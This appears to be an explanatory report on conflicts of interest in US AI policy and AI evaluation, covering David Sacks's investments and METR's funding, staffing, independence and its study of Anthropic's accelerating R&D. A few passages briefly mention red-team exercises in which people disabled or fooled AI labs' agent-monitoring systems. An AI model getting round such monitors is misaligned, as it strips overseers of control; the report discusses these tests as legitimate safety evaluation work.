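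Sacks's AI investments went through a similar process. A White House memo in June described him selling his stakes in xAI, Meta and other large AI companies, according to Axios (2025). He and Craft kept more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics specialist at Washington University in St. Louis, told Michigan Public that Sacks had received "sham ethics waivers" that lacked the objective analysis such documents normally contain.

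He kept so many investments partly because selling them all would have been slow and expensive. Shares in start-ups do not trade on an exchange, and a partner in a venture fund can't easily pull out his portion of each company. But the difficulty of selling did not make the conflict of interest any smaller. The usual alternative is for the official to stay out of decisions that affect the investments, which would have left an AI adviser with little to do.

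### The New York Times investigation and his reply

On 30 November 2025, The New York Times published *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends*, which analysed David Sacks's financial disclosures. It counted 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI that his policies could help. The newspaper said his filings labelled 438 of the technology companies as software or hardware businesses, even though they promoted themselves as AI companies. It also reported that he had given friends in the industry remarkable access to the White House and had pushed to remove obstacles for AI companies, which could bring Nvidia and other giants as much as $200 billion in new sales.

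Sacks called the article the result of a five-month hunt. "Every time we would prove an accusation false, NYT pivoted to the next allegation," he wrote in a post that TheWrap quotes. He attached his lawyers' letter to the newspaper. His spokeswoman said that he had followed the rules for special government employees, that the Office of Government Ethics had decided which investments he had to sell, and that the job had cost him money (*New report examines how David Sacks might profit from Trump administration role*).

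His defence is strongest on legality. A waiver permits what section 208 would otherwise forbid, and the newspaper's main findings were conflicts that the White House knew about and accepted. The ethics office may well have chosen what he had to sell, but the White House decided what he could work on while he kept the rest. The claim that he lost money may also be true of the stakes he sold, but it can't settle the matter without figures for the stakes he kept.

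The number 449 measures the spread of his interests, but not how much he stood to gain. A fund can own a tiny piece of hundreds of companies, and many start-ups fail. The Nvidia example also concerns other people's profits more than his own. A better measure would multiply the size of each stake by the likely effect of a given policy on its value, but the broad value ranges in American disclosure forms make that difficult.

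It is harder to tell whether Sacks's investments changed any decision. He favoured light regulation, which suits an investor in start-ups, but he had argued for it long before he took office. The president who appointed him also wanted it, and revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, so a different adviser might have recommended much the same. The most useful evidence in the Times' account is that some of Sacks's recommendations went against national security advice and alarmed White House colleagues, which suggests that officials in other positions looked at the same facts and disagreed. They could have disagreed for reasons unrelated to money, so this does not show that his investments made the difference.

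By the standard applied to Moskovitz and his foundation's shares, Sacks had the more serious conflict of interest, because he could profit personally and shape policy from inside the government. The evidence that this conflict changed a decision is about as weak as it is for Moskovitz, and the conflict doesn't make Sacks's accusations against Anthropic false.

### Counting 130 days

By September 2025, eight members of Congress, led by Warren, suspected that Sacks had worked more days than his position allowed. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2025), they calculated that he would have reached his limit on 25 July if he had worked every business day. The ethics office counts any day on which an unpaid official does more than trivial work. Craft said Sacks was splitting his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay within the limit, and the White House said it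 counted only the days on which he did the job.

He left on 26 March 2026, saying that his time as a special government employee had ended (Reuters). An official told The Daily Signal that the 130 days he was allowed had not been consecutive. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that is fiercely critical of him, estimates that his service spanned about 292 business days. If he worked on only 130 of them, he did the job a little over two days a week. That is possible only if he did almost no government work from California, even by phone or email. The group adds that nobody enforces the limit and that such employees largely count their own days. A public log of the days he worked could easily have settled the dispute.

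### After the White House

Before he left his old role, Sacks became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, where he can make recommendations on a wider range of technology. He also remains an investor. Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) lists Craft's investments as including Anduril, a defence contractor, and Replit, a start-up that makes AI coding tools. Craft sold its stake in the cryptocurrency company BitGo in 2026. Replit builds on models that other companies train, so it benefits when cheap models are plentiful, and a law that delayed new models or restricted open ones could hurt it.

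Sacks evidently kept his influence after his title changed. *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026) linked Trump's retreat from an AI order in May to Sacks's intervention, as Kahn did. The rules on former officials fit this situation badly. Section 207 stops a former senior official from lobbying his old office for someone else, but it allows him to speak for himself, and it does not apply when he speaks as part of a government job. Sacks could say the same thing as an investor, a friend of the president or co-chair of a federal council, and the law restricts only some of these roles. He would have broken it only if he had spoken on behalf of a company, and press reports do not establish that he did.

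### Other officials with a stake in AI

Several of his fellow council members, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and the investor Marc Andreessen, have larger and more obvious interests. The law makes it easier to waive conflicts of interest for outside members of such committees by letting the government decide that its need for their expertise outweighs the risk of bias. That is reasonable for a body that only gives advice, as long as readers know who wrote the advice, but less so if the president treats the council's co-chair as his main adviser on AI.

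The most powerful officials face the weakest limits on conflicts of interest. Section 208 does not apply to the president, the vice president or members of Congress. Trump therefore needed no waiver to keep his large stakes in businesses that his policies could help, which NBC New York noted in March 2025. Members of Congress may own and trade shares in the companies they legislate on if they report each trade within 45 days. Senator Dave McCormick of Pennsylvania is married to Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, and can vote on bills that would regulate her employer. His marriage is a conflict of interest by the definition used for Karnofsky's. Testing whether it has affected his votes would require comparing them with those of similar Republican senators who have no link to a lab.

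## How independent METR is of the labs it evaluates

No law requires the staff of a private nonprofit such as METR to file financial disclosures, as American officials must. Most of what outsiders know about METR's ties comes from its website, a tax filing and the public careers of the people involved. The New York Post and Sacks, among others, have questioned its independence because of such ties.

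### From ARC Evals to METR

Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced on 19 September 2023 that its testing team would leave, and the team became METR on 4 December, according to METR's *Updates*. Also in September, Anthropic named Christiano a trustee of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. So for up to eleven weeks, the head of METR's parent organisation also had a say in choosing some of Anthropic's directors. He gave up the trusteeship in April 2024, when he joined the government.

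METR's *Featured Research* lists its assessments by date and includes none of an Anthropic model between March 2023 and October 2024, so METR published no test of Claude while Christiano was a trustee. But the team did publish a favourable post about responsible scaling policies on 26 September 2023, the month Anthropic adopted the first one. METR had its own motive for praising these policies, because it had helped to invent the idea.

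The accounts also suggest a real separation. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* reproduces figures from METR's tax filing for 2024. Six people on the filing's list of officers and best-paid staff each received between $52,375 and $94,127 from a related organisation, presumably ARC, which may have kept them on its payroll early in the year. METR's net assets at the end of 2024 equalled its surplus for the year to the dollar ($5,404,631), so the new organisation apparently started with no net assets. Christiano is not on the list. The only person listed only as a director is Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, another AI safety research nonprofit, and METR paid him nothing.

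### Staff who came from labs and grantmakers

METR's staff includes former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR has to hire people who might otherwise work at a lab, because the labs' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained a model.

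A former job can leave a person loyal to a company or angry with it. WIRED reported in December 2025 that the economist Tom Cunningham had left OpenAI because he thought its economic research was turning into advocacy for the company. He now works at METR. He seems unlikely to favor OpenAI, but a strict conflict-of-interest rule might still bar him from evaluating its models because he could be biased against it.

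The prospect of a future job at a lab may influence evaluators more than a past job there, just as patent examiners favoured firms that might hire them. METR's 2024 filing lists nobody who earned more than about $275,000, including benefits and pay from the related organisation. Labs often offer experienced researchers more than that, not counting shares. A METR employee who wants to double her income therefore has only a few obvious places to apply, and METR tests the models of most of them. METR's staff page lists only current employees, so it doesn't show how many former ones went to a lab or what they had written about it beforehand.

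METR has also hired from the organisations that fund AI safety. Ajeya Cotra, who joined its technical staff recently, had worked at Open Philanthropy since at least 2018. A colleague spent seven years at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds support METR. Neither organisation is a lab, so these hires are better evidence about METR's relations with its donors than about its relations with Anthropic.

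### The marriage of Ajeya Cotra and Paul Christiano

Cotra is married to Christiano. Nearly every independence rule covers spouses, though none would cover the friendships and old acquaintances that account for most personal connections in this small field.

Critics who use Cotra's marriage to Christiano to connect METR to Anthropic are relying on his former trusteeship. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* notes that Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk led METR's first Frontier Risk Report, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR published the risk report in May 2026, more than two years after Christiano stopped being a trustee.

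His seat on the OpenAI Foundation's board is a bigger problem. Since September 2026 Cotra's husband has had a legal duty to the organisation that controls OpenAI, and METR has continued to assess the company. In October it published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, which one would not expect from an evaluator protecting the company. Still, METR should keep Cotra away from decisions about OpenAI while her husband is on the board. Christiano has promised something similar in his government job.

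Critics also point to an office building that METR shares with lab staff. This makes the two groups more likely to socialize, but an auditor would not lose her independence just because a client worked in the same building. It would be different if a lab were METR's landlord and charged it less than the market rent.

### Where the money comes from

METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and its 2024 filing is consistent with that. METR received $13.6 million in contributions and nothing for "program services", the line where a nonprofit would normally report fees for testing a model. The filing doesn't rule out a gift from a lab, which would be counted among the contributions, because American charities don't have to name their donors publicly.

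METR's first large funding came through the Audacious Project, which is housed at the conference organisation TED and brings donors together to pay for big projects. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $38 million for Canary, a joint programme with RAND to develop tests for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million of this was for METR. METR also reportedly received $10 million through RAND. The announcement does not mention this payment, which may be part of the $17 million or separate from it, so adding the two figures could count the same money twice.

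Protos doubled the $71 million that METR raised in the six months to August 2026 and reported "annualized funding commitments of $142M". This is misleading because a commitment can cover several years and METR may not raise as much in the next six months. At METR's 2024 rate of spending, $71 million would last more than eight years, or just under three if it tripled its spending.

METR's website thanks a long list of donors but, apart from the Audacious grant, METR has not published what each one gave. Several of them, or the people behind them, have invested in Anthropic:

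| Donor or source named by METR | Connection to a lab |
|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (recommends grants) | Directs much of the giving of Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round |
| Schmidt Sciences | Co-founded by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, who invested in the same round |
| Individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm | The firm bought Anthropic shares from the bankrupt exchange FTX in 2024 and invested again in 2025 |
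| David Farhi | The name appears among the authors of OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report of 2023 |
| Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden | They pool gifts, so METR's list does not show whose money it is |

METR's list doesn't include Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving, even under its old name, Open Philanthropy, which weakens Bass's theory that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares pay for METR. The documented connection is a 2022 grant from Open Philanthropy to ARC, when METR was still one of ARC's teams. The list ends with "many others", and some of Moskovitz's money could reach METR through a pooled fund, but Bass would have to trace that payment before saying METR depends on it. Tallinn and Schmidt are better examples for his argument than Moskovitz.

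The list also includes the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and Britain's AI Security Institute, which have no obvious reason to want Anthropic to prosper. Endowments as large as Pew's and Packard's probably own some Google or Microsoft shares through ordinary funds, so a rule against donors with any stake in AI would leave METR with few donors. Having twenty donors makes it easier for METR to risk annoying one of them, but without the amounts, nobody outside METR can tell whether the donations are similar in size or one is much larger than the rest.

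### The ban on gifts from lab employees

METR's *Why donate?* says that METR "cannot accept donations made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". The words "at the direction of" also cover gifts that a wealthy employee might make through a charitable fund that follows his wishes.

The rule used to be looser. In her undated fundraising post, Barnes wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual lab employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of METR's funding. She listed this as an example of a conflicting incentive. To its credit, METR has since stopped accepting these gifts, but the change leaves some uncertainty about older ones. If the David Farhi on the list is the OpenAI researcher, he could have given legitimately under the old policy, or under the new one after leaving the company. METR could clear this up by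 publishing the year of each gift.

Enforcing the ban is also difficult. METR recommends giving through every.org, a donation website that passes the money on in batches. A lab employee could easily break the rule with a $200 gift unless the website tells METR who gave and METR looks up where they work. Small gifts hardly matter, so METR could reasonably check only large ones.

A bigger weakness is that the ban covers employees but not investors. An Anthropic engineer with $100,000 of shares cannot give METR $50, but Tallinn's fund can recommend much larger gifts even though he could gain billions from the company's success. If the concern is that a donor wants the lab to do well, the ban should cover investors too, though METR may think employees are different because they have to please the lab's managers. The ban also doesn't address former employees, who may keep their shares when they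 leave. If any of Anthropic's co-founders retire, METR will have to decide whether to accept part of the wealth they have pledged to give away.

### Free tokens

The labs do give METR free access to their models, including some the public can't buy, and what METR calls "significant free tokens". Tokens are the small chunks of text that labs normally bill customers for. An AI agent working on a hard task for hours can use millions of them, and METR runs such tasks many times.

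Some of this free access is reasonable, because METR couldn't test a secret model without the lab's help, and a lab could make scrutiny expensive if METR had to pay for each test. But METR also uses the tokens for its own research and engineering. Barnes wrote that several labs provided continuing free access for research even when METR was not evaluating a model. That is closer to a gift, and METR would have to replace it with money from donors if a lab withdrew it. METR does not publish what the tokens would have cost, although it must have records of how many it used. Few people would care if the total were $200,000 a year, but if it were $20 million, METR's statement that it takes no money from labs would be much less reassuring, though still accurate.

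METR's record shows how much it needs the labs' cooperation. Its research page marks each assessment as either a partnership or having no company involvement. By September 2026 the page listed 22 assessments, 19 of them partnerships. The other three covered models that anyone can download, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. The page listed no assessment of an American lab's model done without that lab's participation.

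Of the 22 assessments on the same list, nine concern only OpenAI, seven concern only Anthropic, and three cover both. METR depends on all the big labs for access, but on this evidence it does not depend on Anthropic more than on OpenAI. This counts against describing METR as Anthropic's own inspector.

### What METR's conflict policy promises

METR calls accurate and impartial assessments its "highest priority". According to the summary of its conflict of interest policy, METR commits to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing the rest in the reports they affect. It says it accepts no payment for assessing risks. A small part of its income comes from a contract to help the European AI Office, which regulates the labs.

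The commitment to disclose has a gap. If METR keeps an employee out of a project because of her husband's job, it may consider the conflict dealt with and leave it out of the report. Readers would then not know whether METR had noticed the conflict. METR could easily add a sentence to each report naming the people who stayed out of the assessment and explaining why.

METR also sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to available only to a closed group inside the organisation, and *How we protect confidential information* (2026) lists funding and relationships with labs among the subjects sorted this way. There are innocent reasons for this, since some donors want privacy and the labs share real secrets, but METR can still decide to withhold facts about its own independence.

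METR has been unusually frank about one effect of its dependence on the labs. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot that the four companies joined voluntarily. METR acknowledged offering them a "silent exit option", apparently a way to withdraw without the public knowing, and contesting relatively few of the redactions they wanted. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

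METR stands by its conclusions, and careful writers leave out claims they can't defend. But METR itself raised the matter as something readers should know when they judge the report. A customer choosing between labs, or a legislator deciding which one to watch, would have liked the comparisons. The omissions are better evidence about METR's independence than the marriage or the donor list, because they show METR's choices about what to publish and not just a possible motive for them. However, those choices favoured all four labs, so they do not support the claim that METR serves Anthropic in particular.

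### METR and the rules for financial auditors

Accountants who audit American public companies must follow detailed independence rules, mainly from the SEC. An auditor fails the SEC's general test if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would doubt her ability to judge impartially. More specific rules cover shares, relatives, jobs and payments. METR is not a financial auditor and breaks no law if it falls short of these rules, but they show which ties to a client an older profession considers too close.

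| Rule for auditors of public companies | METR's situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody on the audit team or supervising it may own shares in the client, and nor may their spouses or dependants | Anthropic requires its evaluators to have no stake in it; the summary of METR's policy has no rule on shares | Pass for Anthropic if everyone complies; unclear for other labs |
| No close relative of the team may be a director of the client or of an organisation that controls it | Cotra's husband joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026 | Fail for any OpenAI work she does or supervises; pass for Anthropic |
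| A former employee of the client may not help audit a period when she worked there | Several staff came from labs | Pass for models developed after they left |
| The fee may not depend on the result | METR charges no fee | Pass |
| Gifts from the client must be trivial, and other dealings must be on ordinary commercial terms | Labs supply free tokens for METR's own research | Probably fail |
| An auditor may not check her own work | METR advised labs on the safety frameworks it now helps to assess | Fail in part |
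| No rule on donors who own shares in the client | Several donors, or the people behind them, have invested in Anthropic | Does not apply |

Under the rule on shares, owning a single share is enough to disqualify an auditor. METR's former lab employees are the people there most likely to own some, since labs pay part of their salaries in stock. Anthropic has made the rule a condition for the evaluators it admits. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that they may hold no stake in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. The ban on dependence is hard to reconcile with free tokens and a desk in Anthropic's office, unless "dependence" has a narrower meaning than usual. Anthropic's flotation has made the rule on shares easier to obey, since former employees can now sell theirs on the stock exchange, whereas OpenAI's former staff have had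 to wait for the company to organise a sale.

Critics have paid too little attention to the rule against checking one's own work. METR prototyped the idea behind the labs' safety frameworks and has advised labs on writing them. When it now reviews whether Anthropic's risk reports are sound, it is partly judging a method it recommended. This matters even if nobody is corrupt, because a person who has promoted safety frameworks for three years will find it harder than a stranger would to conclude that they do not work. An accounting firm avoids this problem by refusing to audit a system it has designed, but in 2023 hardly anyone except METR and the labs knew how to design a safety framework.

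In terms of fees, METR is more independent than an accounting firm. Companies pay their own auditors, so an accounting firm loses income when it loses a client. METR would lose no fee if Anthropic stopped cooperating, but it would lose access, and without access it would have much less to show its donors.

The rules for auditors do not cover donors because accounting firms have none. To extend the rules to donors, a legislator would have to set a limit, such as allowing no more than 10% of an evaluator's income to come from people or foundations with a material stake in a lab it assesses. METR would need to publish how much each donor gave before anyone could tell whether it met such a limit.

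Accountants also have someone to enforce their rules. A regulator inspects accounting firms, and the SEC can punish a firm that breaks the rules and make its client pay for a new audit. METR enforces its own rules, so readers have to rely heavily on its word for the results in the table.

### Gyges's case against METR

METR has embarrassed Anthropic, which is the best reply to Gyges's complaint that the two are too close socially. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported METR's finding in November 2026 that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, although Amodei had called for the industry to slow down. Anthropic was then two weeks away from pricing its shares, and Cotra added in public that it seemed to have crossed a threshold in its own safety policy, a remark quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards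 Potential RSI in 2027*.

Bass could answer that the finding may have helped the flotation, because investors like to hear that a company is speeding up. That is a fair point about the speed, but not about the broken threshold. It applies even less to METR's work in the spring, when a researcher inside Anthropic disabled or fooled some of the company's monitoring systems with modest effort, a result investors would not welcome. These episodes show that METR's friendships have not stopped it from publishing damaging findings. They do not prove that it reports everything it finds, and the omissions from the Frontier Risk Report suggest that it sometimes holds back.

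The staffing numbers support Gyges. METR's website lists 25 technical staff, not counting its leadership and policy teams. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees access close to that of its own risk staff, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. These six can't share what they learn with their colleagues, including the METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects, so they can't easily help with other labs. If five labs each took a team of six, METR would need 30 people, which is more than all its listed technical staff, and would have nobody left for its research.

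METR can reply that it has $71 million to hire with. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that between March and June it recruited researchers from top doctoral programmes, made some contractors permanent and found an experienced chief operating officer. That should help within a year or two, though new graduates will need time to learn where a lab's weak points are. METR also doesn't have to inspect every lab itself, because Amodei's proposal allows a different organisation to work inside each company. That would also reduce the damage if one evaluator turned out to be biased.

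Gyges's best objection is that METR has no authority over Anthropic. METR can't make Anthropic show it anything or stop Anthropic from releasing a model, and Anthropic can end the arrangement. METR's own people made a similar point years ago, when they asked the public not to describe their early tests of GPT-4 and Claude as audits. Those tests were informal pilots under confidentiality agreements, and the GPT-4 testers did not have the final version of the model.

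Publicity can give METR some power, but only if people pay attention. METR may now publish its judgement of Anthropic without the company's approval, apart from limited redactions, and a lab that threw out its evaluators after a bad report would have to explain itself to customers, journalists and shareholders. But a lab can also end an arrangement quietly at a convenient time. The silent exit that METR offered in the spring would have removed even the pressure of publicity.

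But a more independent evaluator would also lack authority over the labs. Britain's AI Security Institute is funded by the government and has no stake in any lab, yet it could not properly test the final version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 safeguards. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argued that such tests achieve little when the testers can't verify that a model is safe and the company doesn't have to listen to them. Replacing METR with people who have no friends at the labs would therefore address Gyges's complaint about friendships but not the one about authority, since only a law can require a lab to admit an evaluator it doesn't want.

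### Apollo Research and Accenture

Other evaluators have chosen different ways to stay independent. Apollo Research, which is best known for testing whether models deceive the people who use them, charges the labs. It argues that evaluation should develop into an ordinary industry, with fair pay for the work. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out four rules:

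- It refuses payment that depends on the result.
- It takes no other grants or investments from an organisation it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
- Anyone with a financial interest in a lab stays out of that lab's evaluation.
- It refuses work that would misrepresent its research.

METR accepts free tokens for research but no fee, while Apollo charges a fee at market value and turns down additional grants. Apollo's approach resembles an accounting firm's and makes it clear what each side is paying for, but it leaves Apollo dependent on repeat business from a handful of customers. Apollo's rule on shares is also milder than the one for auditors. It removes an employee with a financial interest from the project, but would let the firm continue the work without asking what the employee's spouse owns. In January 2026 Apollo announced that it would become a public benefit corporation, which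 can have shareholders but also commits itself to a social purpose. Who those shareholders are will matter as much for Apollo's independence as the list of donors does for METR's.

Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic hired as an evaluator, has a more ordinary commercial conflict. It earns money when its clients trust Claude, so a report that Claude is dangerous would hurt its own sales. In December 2025 it formed a business group with Anthropic to sell and install Claude in large companies, and said it would train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude. Under the SEC's rules, a joint business of that kind would normally disqualify an auditor. The evaluation contract is a smaller concern. It pays nearly three times as much in a year as METR raised in its best six months, but Accenture's annual revenue is about $70 billion, so losing the contract would make little difference to it.

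Sacks's complaint of 13 September was about METR, whose ties to Anthropic are mostly through donors and former colleagues. If his concern is independence, Accenture should worry him more, because Anthropic pays Accenture and Accenture sells Anthropic's product.

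## What evaluators inside the labs can see and publish

METR's friendships and donors may give it reasons to go easy on Anthropic, but whether it does so has to be judged by its conduct. Between the summer and November of 2026, METR worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI under agreements that differed in how much it could see and how much of that it could publish.

### The terms of 15 October 2026

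A month after Amodei promised to host embedded evaluators, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had sent the first team, with access close to an employee's. Its six members have company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's employees may tell them whatever they would tell a colleague who works on alignment risk, the danger that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged material and the models' internal architecture. Clubic explains that Anthropic worries the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it.

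The team may publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto a report, but it can make METR remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may then say publicly that it thinks a removal was unjustified, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed information.

Other evaluators get less. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers:

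| Tier | Access | Publication | Named evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic may redact, and the evaluator may object publicly | None |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

So far, Anthropic has therefore kept Amodei's September promise that evaluators would publish without editorial control in METR's case. But it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by evaluators it has not worked with before. These presumably include Accenture, the only evaluator Anthropic is known to pay. If so, Anthropic can withhold Accenture's reports.

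Clubic reports that Anthropic and Accenture each plan to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. So the $1 billion that The American Conservative gave as the price of the contract may be Anthropic's total planned spending, with Accenture's fee only a part of it. Anthropic says that a government or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for such work.

Either side can presumably end the arrangement at will, since neither CNA nor Clubic mentions a minimum term or a notice period. The right to object in public protects METR against heavy redaction, but it would help little if Anthropic ended the arrangement before the team finished a report. METR would be better protected if the contract let it publish what it had already found.

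A team of six can also review only so much material. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs points out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the team will have as many documents to deal with as an employee does. He expects keeping up with them to take most of its capacity, and he would treat its findings as results from a pilot.

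### How the labs bargained over publication

Anthropic may have wanted tighter control than it got. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters investigation carried in The Indian Express, cites two people familiar with the talks as saying that on 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators published. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved past that demand. The labs feared that embedded evaluators would carry secrets to competitors, and discussed having lab employees watch them and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

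Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that the evaluators it already knew had control over their own methods, conclusions and publications. If the anonymous account is right, the company spent about three weeks privately resisting something its chief executive had publicly offered, and then largely conceded it to METR. Ordinary bargaining could explain this as well as bad faith could, because a lawyer's first draft usually asks for more than the client expects to get.

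More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter demanding that evaluators have control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. On 14 October METR asked developers for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The terms Anthropic announced the next day largely meet the request for openness, and according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, METR promised that its report would describe the limitations of its work. It is unclear from CNA's account whether Anthropic also agreed to private interviews or a publication timetable. Without a timetable, a lab that cannot veto a report may still be able to delay it by arguing over redactions until the model is on sale.

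### METR's separate engagements

METR published its finding that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace of development three weeks after this announcement, but the finding did not come from the embedded team. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, said that the study began well before the embedded programme and was separate from it. METR published a second report on Anthropic the same day. The agreements behind these projects gave the labs different powers over what METR could publish.

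| Engagement | Lab | Dates | What the lab could remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the Hugging Face attack, with Redwood Research | OpenAI | Summer 2026 | OpenAI removed non-public information |
| Study of how far AI speeds up research | Anthropic | 12 August to 29 October; published 5 November | Any non-public information |
| Review of the automated research section of Anthropic's August risk report | Anthropic | Published 5 November | Enough to keep METR from giving more detailed estimates |
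| Embedded team | Anthropic | Announced 15 October | Only set categories |

METR's list of updates, with its latest entries dated 5 November, does not identify any of them as the embedded team's work, so the November reports do not test the October terms.

### How METR measured the speed of research

METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of the change was due to AI helping to build AI. Anthropic gave it test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, internal forecasts, and interviews with staff.

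The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. METR compared how fast that number rose before and after October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* quotes the result that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate includes models that Anthropic had not released. An earlier estimate, given in the documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model, left out the newest of these models and was 1.7.

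Taking other evidence into account as well, METR judged overall that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times as fast, which means a year of work at Anthropic now produces what used to take between about 16 months and three years.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it was very unsure of that number. Most of the help came from models assisting human researchers. METR saw no sign of an obstacle that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the study and had little confidence in this conclusion.

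It also gave reasons the central estimate could be wrong. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in messier work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. On the other hand, the pace could pick up further as Anthropic automates more of its research.

### Whether Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration

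In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that the work was not yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports. Beside METR's headline figure this looks like an obvious understatement, but the two numbers measure different things. METR compared the present with the past, and Anthropic compared its research with what it would be if nobody there used AI. Suppose the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without that extra help the pace would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI is making development about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. (The true figure is somewhat higher, because researchers already had some help from AI in the earlier period.)

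The August report also covered events only up to 15 July, while METR's estimate is for October, as thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

Better evidence comes from METR's second report of 5 November, for which METR read the public risk report, a private version and other data Anthropic had not released. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. That judgement is about what the public report conveyed at the time, so the later date of the speed study does not account for the understatement. It doesn't show that anyone at Anthropic meant to mislead, since a cautious author with fast-moving data could have made the same mistake. Because of the redactions, readers can't tell how large the mistake was.

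METR had found a related fault six months earlier. METR (2026) reviewed the same section of Anthropic's February report and said plainly on 8 May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One complaint was that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of AI speeding up research substantially before automating all of it, which is roughly what METR later found. A footnote in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that the criticism applies to Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, not to Mythos Preview.

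METR's treatment of staff surveys is a useful check on bias, because it discounted both a reassuring survey and an alarming one. In the February report, Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR thought this survey gave little information about the overall risk, because of its sample size, its wording and the known difficulty of getting reliable answers to such questions. In November, employees who used the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, and METR called this very weak evidence as well. An evaluator protecting Anthropic would have been tempted to accept the first survey, and one that profits from alarm, as Bass says METR does, would have put the second in its headline.

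The result also seems to have surprised METR. Zvi Mowshowitz writes that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. If he is right, METR did not simply confirm what it already believed. The choice of what to study could still be somewhat biased, since Anthropic decides which data to offer and METR decides which offers to accept.

### Anthropic's redactions and McCandlish's defence

Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for the speed study. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German republication of the study, includes METR's statement on the subject. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on anything Anthropic had removed. It provided a table of the important evidence, marking what it could and could not discuss. But it conceded that the public has to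 rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal for questions of this importance. Even researchers at METR and Anthropic, who could see the evidence, were very unsure how to combine it.

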